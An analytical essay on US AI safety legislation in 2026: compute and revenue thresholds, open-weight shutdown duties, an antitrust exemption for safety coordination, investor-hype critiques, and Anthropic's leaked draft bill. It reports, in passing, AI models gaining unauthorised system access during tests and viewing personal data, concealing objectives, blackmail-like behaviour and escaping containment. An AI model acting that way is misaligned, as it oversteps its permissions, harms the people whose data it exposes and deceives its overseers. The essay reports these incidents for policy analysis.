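Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every company $20 million a year for staff, testing and outside audits. This invented figure shows how the burden changes with company size. The last column shows the effect of exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that American laws often use.

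| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with a $500 million exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The exemption spares the smallest company all compliance costs, which would probably have forced it to close or leave the business the law covers. This answers the most common form of the objection, that safety laws would put very small startups out of business. However, the exemption doesn't help the company with $600 million in revenue, which still pays 113 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does. If its profit margin is 10% before the law, compliance takes a third of its profit.

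The exemption also discourages companies just below the threshold from growing. A company with $499 million in revenue that adds $2 million more takes on $20 million in compliance costs. At a 10% profit margin, it would need about $700 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did before. Some companies would stay small or sell themselves to a larger one, and the most likely buyers are the leading labs. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as a company grows, or by having the government do the testing at public expense.

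In practice, a lab with dozens of models and thousands of staff has more to audit and may spend several times as much as a mid-sized rival. But the $68 billion company would have to spend about $2.3 billion a year to bear the same 3.3% burden as the $600 million one.

The compute threshold matters at least as much as the revenue threshold. If a chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $560 million, and a $20 million compliance bill adds less than 4%. A company that can afford the run can also afford the bill, so the price of chips keeps small companies out. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the run costs about $5.6 million, and the compliance bill is more than three times as much. Sacks's argument is therefore weak against a rule that covers only today's frontier but strong against one that starts at a hundredth of that compute, unless a revenue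 threshold protects small companies.

### Rules that open-weight developers cannot meet

Some rules would burden a company because of how it releases its models, whatever its size. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes the bill's aim of making developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". A lab that sells access through its own servers can do this by turning the servers off, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't, because thousands of other people may have copies. If the duty covers those copies, the developer can't comply however much money it has, and must stop publishing the weights. If the duty covers only copies the developer runs itself, publishing remains legal, but the law doesn't apply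 to the copies other people run.

Closed labs would gain from a rule that ended open release. Open-weight models compete with theirs, and any company with enough chips can run one without paying the developer for each use. In July Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting to be rid of this competition. He objected to attempts to label Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property, which he said would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he gave two American examples, the startup Thinking Machines and the coding tool Cursor, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Discouraging the use of Chinese models could therefore also hurt American companies that compete with the labs.

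But the harm to competition doesn't settle whether open release is safe. A lab can withdraw a closed model if it discovers a dangerous ability, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. This makes shutdown duties impossible for open-weight developers to meet, and it is also why someone might want such duties. A fairer rule might require more thorough testing of open models before release and impose no further duties on those that pass. Developers of capable open models would still bear a heavier burden than closed labs, but they could meet it.

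The defenders of open models have commercial backers too. Four days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promised to build and share open tools. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more people do either. Yandle's story applies equally to this coalition and to the labs.

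### Permission to coordinate

The labs could also gain from an exception to antitrust law, as competition law is called in the US, which may prevent them from agreeing to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei asked for an exception to cover the labs' safety talks. Sacks replied that making a safe product was a basic obligation, and that the labs seemed to be bargaining over it. Lyakhov reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was concerned that the companies wanted both more regulation and special antitrust treatment, which might create barriers to competition.

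Stigler's reasoning shows why requesting both regulation and an antitrust exemption is more worrying than requesting either alone. If the leading labs agreed to release new models less often, each would save on training and feel less pressure to cut prices. But a company outside the agreement could keep improving its models and take their customers, so the agreement would tend to help outsiders and might soon collapse. An exemption alone is therefore a rather poor way to protect the leading labs. Regulation that kept outsiders from catching up would let the labs keep the savings.

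The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies when they exchange information about defined security risks, such as theft of a model by a foreign adversary, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, or AI that improves itself in ways that create those dangers. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce such risks.

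The bill has several safeguards:

- Reducing the risk must be the "exclusive purpose" of the cooperation, with no more than an insubstantial part of it serving other ends.
- A company that is sued must prove that it qualifies for the exemption.
- Before an agreed delay begins, the companies must notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
- The Attorney General may ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if it is likely to increase the risks overall.

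The weak point is that the companies need only notify the department, without waiting for an answer, and the department must keep the notice secret. Customers and rivals could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but they might never learn that the agreement existed.

The sponsors' summaries make the bill sound narrower than it is. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes agreements to delay or limit the deployment of "high-risk AI models", but the bill also covers development and training, and it isn't limited to high-risk models. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the bill's text, that prohibition refers only to the clause on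 sharing information, not the one on agreed delays. This gap matters less than it might, because an agreement to fix prices would still fail the "exclusive purpose" test. But companies can weaken competition without fixing prices, by holding back a better product.

The bill's supporters resemble the coalitions Yandle described. Schiff's list of them includes Google, two technology trade associations and safety groups such as Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Sunny Gandhi of Encode argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill also has support from people who worry about monopoly. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, accepted that exchanges between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was drafted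 well enough to minimise the danger. Senators had also tried to pass a narrow exemption as part of the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Others doubt that the labs need an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest.

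For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts whether antitrust law should give special protection to an agreement among rivals to slow down for safety. The most common answer was that Congress should not pass an exemption, but that guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited the Supreme Court's decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is unsafe.

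That precedent makes an agreed slowdown legally riskier than sharing a warning about a security flaw, so the labs' worry about a slowdown is reasonable. A review letter might address that worry, because the Justice Department would see the plan first and could refuse. The bill would let the labs begin without the department's answer. Requiring approval, and publishing as much of each notice as security allowed, would make abuse much harder while still allowing an honest agreement.

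### How companies come to influence the rules

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or even dishonesty. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies help determine which problems officials consider. Thirteen described direct advocacy, and ten described influence over academic research, for example through funding. Nine mentioned the management of information, which is a particular problem in AI because officials often depend on the labs to tell them what the newest models can do.

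The study only partly supports the critics. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others, whereas Sacks fears strict rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Both outcomes are possible, since a company with influence over a bill can get a duty removed or keep one that hurts its rivals. The study's seventeen interviews also cover only how experts think influence works, not how much it has changed any law.

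The bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic is a newer example of the same process. Companies often send legislators draft text, and the staff of a frontier lab may well know more about training runs than anyone in Congress. But whoever writes the first draft picks the threshold, and others then have to argue for changing it. A company might choose 10²⁵ FLOP out of caution or to burden smaller rivals, and we can't tell which from the number alone. The company's response to a proposal for a higher threshold or an exemption for small companies would be better evidence of its motive.

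### Whether a rule can help incumbents and still be right

A safety law might be good even if the critics are correct that it would help the leading labs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the view of the economist Sam Peltzman, who defends a softer version of Stigler's theory, that some rules may do good on balance and still reduce competition. For example, the Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

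An exemption for small companies preserves more competition, but it assumes that small companies are safe. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise until few guardrails remain. The risk grows as AI advances, because small companies will become able to afford to train models as capable as today's frontier models. If today's frontier models are dangerous, those models will be too, because the amount of help someone needs to build a biological weapon doesn't rise as the frontier advances.

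Amodei estimated in 2023 that training algorithms become twice as effective roughly every year. At that rate, it would take between six and seven years before a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could match what 10²⁷ FLOP achieves now. Training on a stronger model's answers could shorten that time considerably. A low threshold would therefore cover too many models at first and become more useful later, which is an argument for starting with a high threshold and letting a regulator lower it when tests show that smaller models have become dangerous.

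A proposed rule is best compared with the least burdensome rule that would make people equally safe. That rule might require a small company with a dangerous model to pass the same tests as a large one, with the government paying for them, and might place no duties at all on a small company with a harmless model. Both changes would remove much of the leading labs' advantage without making anyone less safe, so a lab that wants the law only for safety has little reason to oppose them.

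## The case that the warnings are aimed at investors

In the capture argument, labs profit only if a law passes. Other critics think the warnings help the companies financially even if Congress does nothing, because a warning that may give a senator a reason to regulate also suggests to investors that the company has built something that could transform the economy. Investors are also more likely to believe a claim about a product's power when it sounds like an admission of danger.

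### Where the argument came from

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay on what he called "criti-hype". He was criticizing technology companies' critics more than the companies themselves. He thought many critics spread the industry's inflated claims by accepting them and then calling the technology terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors", meaning the exaggerated claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. A critic who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating what Zuckerberg tells investors.

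A Vice podcast with Vinsel as its guest applied the idea to AI and described doom as what "people tell you when they're selling something". This accusation is more serious than the original. Outsiders issued most of the warnings about social media, but AI labs issue many of the warnings about AI, so a critic can accuse them of exaggerating on purpose.

Few of the critics in 2026 go that far. Quartz said the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI, might be sincere, but called its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude the same day. That is thin evidence, since a company that constantly updates its product will release an update close to any essay. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but doesn't extend the same trust to Altman or Musk. Karpf still complains that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial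 ambitions", citing the fact that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

OpenAI did better by that test, since Altman postponed its share offering and gave safety work as the reason. But OpenAI's finances suggest it may have had other reasons to wait.

### What the labs need from investors

Anthropic completed its offering in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, and they closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

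The company had updated its offering documents on 2 November with third-quarter results. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, against $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. The notes gain value as Anthropic does, and the company must record the increase as a loss. The net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, including a similar charge of $94 billion.

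Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence of what it needs. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so the commitments due within 12 months would use up all its revenue for that period, and the total equals about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic isn't short of cash, since it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, before the offering. But it can meet commitments on this scale only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep supplying money.

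In August *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion for its own market (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). Such estimates count all potential spending in the areas a product could serve, not expected sales. Anthropic's current revenue is about 0.2% of its estimate. The estimate is roughly the size of the American economy, and analysts called it as much marketing as mathematics (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*).

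OpenAI also depends on investors. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). When it filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) and hoped for a valuation of up to $1 trillion (The Business Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic*, 2026). With spending so far above revenue, OpenAI might want better results before it shows its accounts to the public.

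### How a warning could raise a share price

Suppose investors think an AI company has a 20% chance of being worth $5 trillion and an 80% chance of being worth $500 billion. They would value it at $1.4 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at the end of November. If a frightening essay then convinces them that the technology is more powerful than they had thought, and they raise the chance of the better outcome to 25%, their valuation rises by $225 billion to $1.625 trillion.

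But the essay may also make investors expect a strict law. Suppose they expected none before reading it, and the law would halve the value of the better outcome. The essay still raises the share price if investors now put the chance of the law below 36%, but lowers it if they put the chance higher.

The investor theory is therefore most plausible when strict regulation looks unlikely, as it roughly did in September 2026, when Trump refused to slow AI down. In May 2023, senators of both parties liked the idea of a federal AI agency, so Altman took a bigger risk by asking for licences, unless he expected them to keep rivals out.

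Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher, at $106.45, on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to the company's next model. The rise was roughly double their early gain and added $190 billion to the company's value, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report. The report describes an opinion in the market that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

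The shares may have risen for other reasons. They had fallen below the offering price the week before, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. The Nasdaq index also rose 1.45%, and Alphabet rose 7.4%. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12%.

If the encryption report moved Anthropic's shares, it would fit the investor theory better than the delay does, because investors would have been rewarding a frightening ability. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had not confirmed the weekend rumours of a breakthrough. A company that wanted to raise its share price by frightening people would have been tempted to confirm them. A researcher would normally separate these causes by comparing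 many such announcements with the way the shares usually move with the market, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before this one.

### What the two audiences hear

If the warnings are for show, we might expect Anthropic to tell lawmakers that its technology is terrifying and investors that it is under control. We can check this by comparing its offering documents with Amodei's November essay.

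| Subject | To investors, in the offering documents | To lawmakers, in the November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | AI has reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" |
| Control | Safety measures may fall behind capabilities, and alignment may become harder to measure | Government agencies or testers they license should test models, and evaluators should work inside the labs |
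| Pace | Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure | The law should block the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities |

Anthropic describes much the same danger to investors as it does elsewhere, and if anything its account to investors is more alarming. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the insurance industry as a whole may not have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

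The real difference is over pace. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes a passage on investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's request for a law that would slow development. The two can be reconciled, because a lab needs computers to serve customers and do safety research as well as to train new models. However, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the company's contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. A slowdown long enough to hold back sales could therefore be ruinous. Anthropic may sincerely want a short slowdown, but investors have good reason to expect it to oppose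 a long one.

OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, so outsiders can't compare it with what Altman tells Congress. In public, he gives investors and Congress the same document. Landymore quotes OpenAI's statement of 30 November, which asks for limits on superintelligence but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mentions the new businesses that AI makes possible.

### Why offering documents are full of disasters

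Anthropic's candour to investors is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because the law encourages it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated something important to investors or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission also requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. A specific warning is a good defence in court if the risk comes true, and shareholders are unlikely to sue over a warning about a catastrophe that never happened. A careful lawyer will therefore include almost anything that could go wrong.

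The same law also restricts what a company may say in public before an offering. When Anthropic announced its draft filing in June, it gave only basic facts and added that the announcement was "not an offer to sell securities". These restrictions exist because publicity can make people want shares without mentioning them, and critics suspect the essays of something similar. But investors who sue over a misleading statement made outside the offering documents generally have to show that the speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about it, which is hard to do with a prediction about superintelligence.

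The incentive to list risks explains some of the length of Anthropic's warnings. According to Mills, they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the warnings from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not known for predicting catastrophe, run to 50,400 words.

The incentive also explains the specific disclosures. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information. A company that describes a risk as merely possible when it has already happened may be misleading its investors, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to insist on including these incidents. This makes the disclosures more credible than a general warning about extinction, which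 nobody can prove false, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have made them voluntarily.

### Telling the two theories apart

Someone who really expected AI to do most human work would believe both that it is dangerous and that its market will be huge, so talk of either can't settle the question. A $30 trillion market makes sense only if AI can do a large share of what people are now paid for, and Amodei has publicly named the upheaval this would cause as one of his fears. The theories make different predictions about three other things.

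The first test of whether the warnings are advertising is which dangers a lab talks about. Some dangers make a model look capable, such as being good enough at biology to help build a weapon. Others make it look unreliable, such as ignoring its instructions, and few businesses want to buy software that might do that. A lab that was only advertising would emphasise the first kind and exaggerate them. Outside testers would have to establish whether the labs exaggerate, but the labs do talk about both kinds. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. A critic could reply that even a warning about a model breaking into computers advertises its skill at hacking, but the same warning gives customers a reason not to trust the model with their passwords.

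The investor theory also predicts that the message will change with the audience. Anthropic's account of the danger stays the same, although the law makes this a weaker point in the company's favour.

Finally, a lab that warns only to raise money would be expected to avoid any restraint that reduces its revenue. The labs' pauses are evidence that they have other motives, to the extent that the pauses were expensive. So is the staff transfer Amodei described in November, when Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

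Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was probably more expensive. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. It has told investors that the fight could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. A company that cared only about its valuation would probably have given in. But the dispute was about how governments may use AI, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will lose money for its principles than that it wants its own research regulated.

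The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. They give legislators reasons to pass strict laws, and they alarm the public. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had been warning about.

The investor theory is weakest at explaining warnings made before there was anything to sell, such as those OpenAI's founders made in 2015. People who cared mainly about money would have been unlikely to start a nonprofit, although the founders did have donors to attract, and warning of a frightening future could give people a good reason to donate.

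## The case that companies want weak rules in place of strong ones

A lab that has warned Congress of catastrophe can hardly oppose all regulation, but it can still try to influence which law passes. The policy experts Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mainly feared that companies would end up with weak rules or none. Critics who share that fear suspect that the labs ask for a law because they expect one anyway and hope a mild one now will prevent a strict one later.

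### Why a company might restrain itself

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this behaviour by adapting a theory from the economics of competition, in which an established company deters newcomers by making the market less profitable to enter. In their model, the newcomer is the public, which can campaign for a law but must spend money and effort to do so. Companies deter the campaign by voluntarily restraining themselves enough that the public would gain too little from it to justify the effort and expense.

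Suppose that a strict law would be worth 30 to the public and cost the industry 25, and that a campaign to pass it would cost the public 10. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 20 better off. If the companies volunteer measures worth 22 to the public, a strict law would add only 8, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. If those measures cost the industry 12, the companies save 13, and the public ends up 2 better off than if it had campaigned and won.

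A selfish motive can therefore produce a good result. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. In the same paper, Maxwell and colleagues found that chemical companies released less toxic material when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat.

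A later paper suggests that companies may not have to offer much to avoid strict rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the groups that usually demand environmental rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three from seeking much stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in an industry joined. The labs' joint standards body and the White House accord are similar voluntary efforts, though people may react differently to AI than to pollution.

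Both works are about voluntary measures, whereas a company that drafts a bill is offering to accept legal duties. Legal duties are better for the public in one way, because the company can't drop them once attention moves elsewhere. But they can be worse if the same law stops anyone from setting stricter rules.

### What preemption adds

*Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress (Adkins and Pepper 2023), explains that the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace state laws explicitly, or by implication if the structure of a federal law shows that Congress meant to. A drafter who wants states to keep a power is therefore wise to say so in the bill.

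ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a federal floor, because states may set stricter water standards than the federal ones and have done so. Its example of a ceiling is the federal pesticide law, which bars states from adding their own label requirements, such as making manufacturers print the word "poison" in red.

Suppose, in the example above, that campaigning in a sympathetic state costs the public 10, but campaigning in Congress costs 26. If federal law sets a ceiling that bars states from passing stricter rules, measures worth only 5 are enough to prevent a campaign, because winning the remaining 25 would cost 26. The public then gets 5, when a state campaign would have left it with 20 after costs. A federal law can therefore leave the public worse off even though each of its measures does some good.

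The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, saw something similar in the debate over toxic chemicals, complaining that the industry and its lobbyists were the main supporters of a federal approach that offered "only modest improvements to national chemical policy". However, an industry may want a single standard simply because fifty state standards are inconvenient. American mattress makers asked for a national fire-safety rule once other states began to follow California, and federal officials proposed one close to California's. Much depends on how strong the federal rule is and how easy it is to strengthen later.

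### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic wrote the text itself, so it is unusually good evidence of the specific rules the company would ask for. Most bills are compromises among many people, which makes it hard to tell what any one company wanted.

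Four days later, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. But Anthropic had also set a standard for itself in June, when it published a legislative proposal alongside Amodei's essay. The table compares that proposal with the leaked draft. The June column follows Amodei, except for the position on state laws, which comes from Quartz (2026). The column for the leaked draft draws on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

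| Subject | Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | The leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | "Unacceptable risks" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| Who decides | The government, in light of an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | A federal court, without deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators |
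| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Bodies that register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and that labs may pay |
| State laws | Remain unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as the proposal | Give way on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | Lay the foundations for a faster, stronger response to new dangers | The Commerce Department may never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

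### How hard it would be to block a model

The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that people will use a model to kill a million others within three years. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths, far above the threshold of 50, but a judge might well decide that nothing is imminent. Amodei's June standard of unacceptable risk would easily cover this case.

The thresholds could also exclude serious incidents. A swarm of agents that broke into hundreds of companies and caused $400 million in damage, but injured nobody, would not meet either one. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, pointed out that the company took the figures from California law. But California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and disclose, and a threshold that is reasonable for disclosure may be too high for deciding what the government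 may stop.

In June Amodei wanted rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers. His proposal was already looser than that, since it let the government block models but did not make every release wait for permission. The draft moved further from aviation rules by making the power to block difficult to use. The Commerce Department would have to show a court that a model was dangerous, and the model would stay available unless the government won.

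One difficulty is that the draft tells judges to decide "without deference". When a company challenges an agency's technical finding, an American court normally upholds the finding if it was reasonable, even if the judge might have reached a different one. Suppose the department's scientists conclude that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and scientists at the lab that built the model conclude that it wouldn't. A deferential judge would uphold the department's finding if its evidence was sound. Under the draft, the judge would have to decide which group of scientists was right. Hashim adds that the department would have to make a detailed case of its own, separate from anything an evaluator had found.

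The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model available. If blocking a model would cost $5 billion, and leaving it available carried a 2% chance of $1 trillion in damage, the judge would have to weigh the $5 billion but not the $20 billion in expected damage. The judge would presumably have heard about the danger already, when deciding whether it met the threshold, but a danger that could kill millions should count for more against the harm from delay than one that only just meets the threshold.

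Calvin claimed that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order against a frontier model. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to Stanciuc, it would also bar every federal agency and official except the Commerce Department from suspending one. Cimino replied that the new power would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account unless the draft exempts those powers. Calvin's claim is plausible, but nobody has tested how far existing law would let a state court stop a frontier model, so we can't tell how much of that power the draft would remove.

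Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the comparison helped the critics. Under section 13 of the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order against an imminent danger before the employer receives notice, and the two sides argue afterwards. He wanted the same sequence for AI because mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo. Open-weight models illustrate his point, since an order issued a week after release can't recall the copies.

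### Who would check the evaluators

Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine the labs' models and practices. They would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

It is normal for a company to pay its inspectors. Listed companies pay their auditors, but those auditors need a licence, and a supervisory board inspects their firms. The draft would instead let evaluators vouch for their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

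The condition on payment would not prevent this. Suppose an evaluator has five labs as clients, each paying $4 million a year. If it writes a severe report about one of them, it still receives the full fee, as the draft requires. But the lab can hire someone else the next year, and the evaluator then loses a fifth of its income. Because there are so few frontier labs, every evaluator would know about this risk when writing its first report.

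Mowshowitz argued that a lenient evaluator could undermine the power to block. The evaluator, chosen by the lab, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so the Commerce Department could have nothing to bring to court. Cimino described the aim as a petition "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", which would be sensible if the government could ensure that the assessment was good.

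Anthropic was already doing more than its draft would have required. The day before the leak, it announced that it had given a team from METR employee-like access. A law that requires less than a company already does would require almost no change from that company, so its support for the law is weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. The law could still be useful, because it would apply to rivals that had not let in any outside team.

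### State laws and later changes

The draft would have displaced parts of three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315). Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had helped to pass all three. These laws are mainly about disclosure, and the draft would have added a federal power to block models, so it was not simply a weaker version of them. The critics' case depends more on the laws that might come next. Hashim thought that stronger state laws were imminent and that a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents had made a stronger federal law possible too.

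The lack of any power to update the rules is a serious fault, because if federal law blocks state laws and the Commerce Department can't set standards, only Congress can strengthen the rules. More than three years after Altman first asked Congress for a frontier AI law, it had not passed one. Hashim contrasts this with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, argued that anyone who displaces state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

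A time limit would have reduced the problem. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have displaced state laws for only three years. If Congress did nothing in that time, the states would regain their powers, so the industry would have a reason to accept a new law. Even so, a safety group complained in June that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By October, safety advocates were presenting its successor as the stronger alternative. Their expectations had risen over the summer, but Anthropic's draft still fell short of a bill that some of them had recently found too weak.

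### What the draft did better

Hashim also found parts of the draft that improved on the FRONTIER Act. He praised its rules on how labs must protect against theft and intrusion, and noted that it included measures for containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment where its developer is running it. The draft also addressed the risks of automated AI research.

These provisions count against the simplest version of the theory, because a company that only wanted the weakest possible law had no obvious reason to add duties that a bill already before Congress lacked or handled less well. Good security is expensive, and rules on automated research would affect work that Anthropic relies on to improve its models. But Anthropic may have expected to meet these duties more easily than its rivals, and duties matter less if the government can't readily enforce them.

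Meanwhile, Sacks was attacking the same draft because its low compute threshold would cover too many companies. He and the safety advocates could both be right, because a law can cover many companies while requiring little of the few that matter most, and such a law would suit a large lab.

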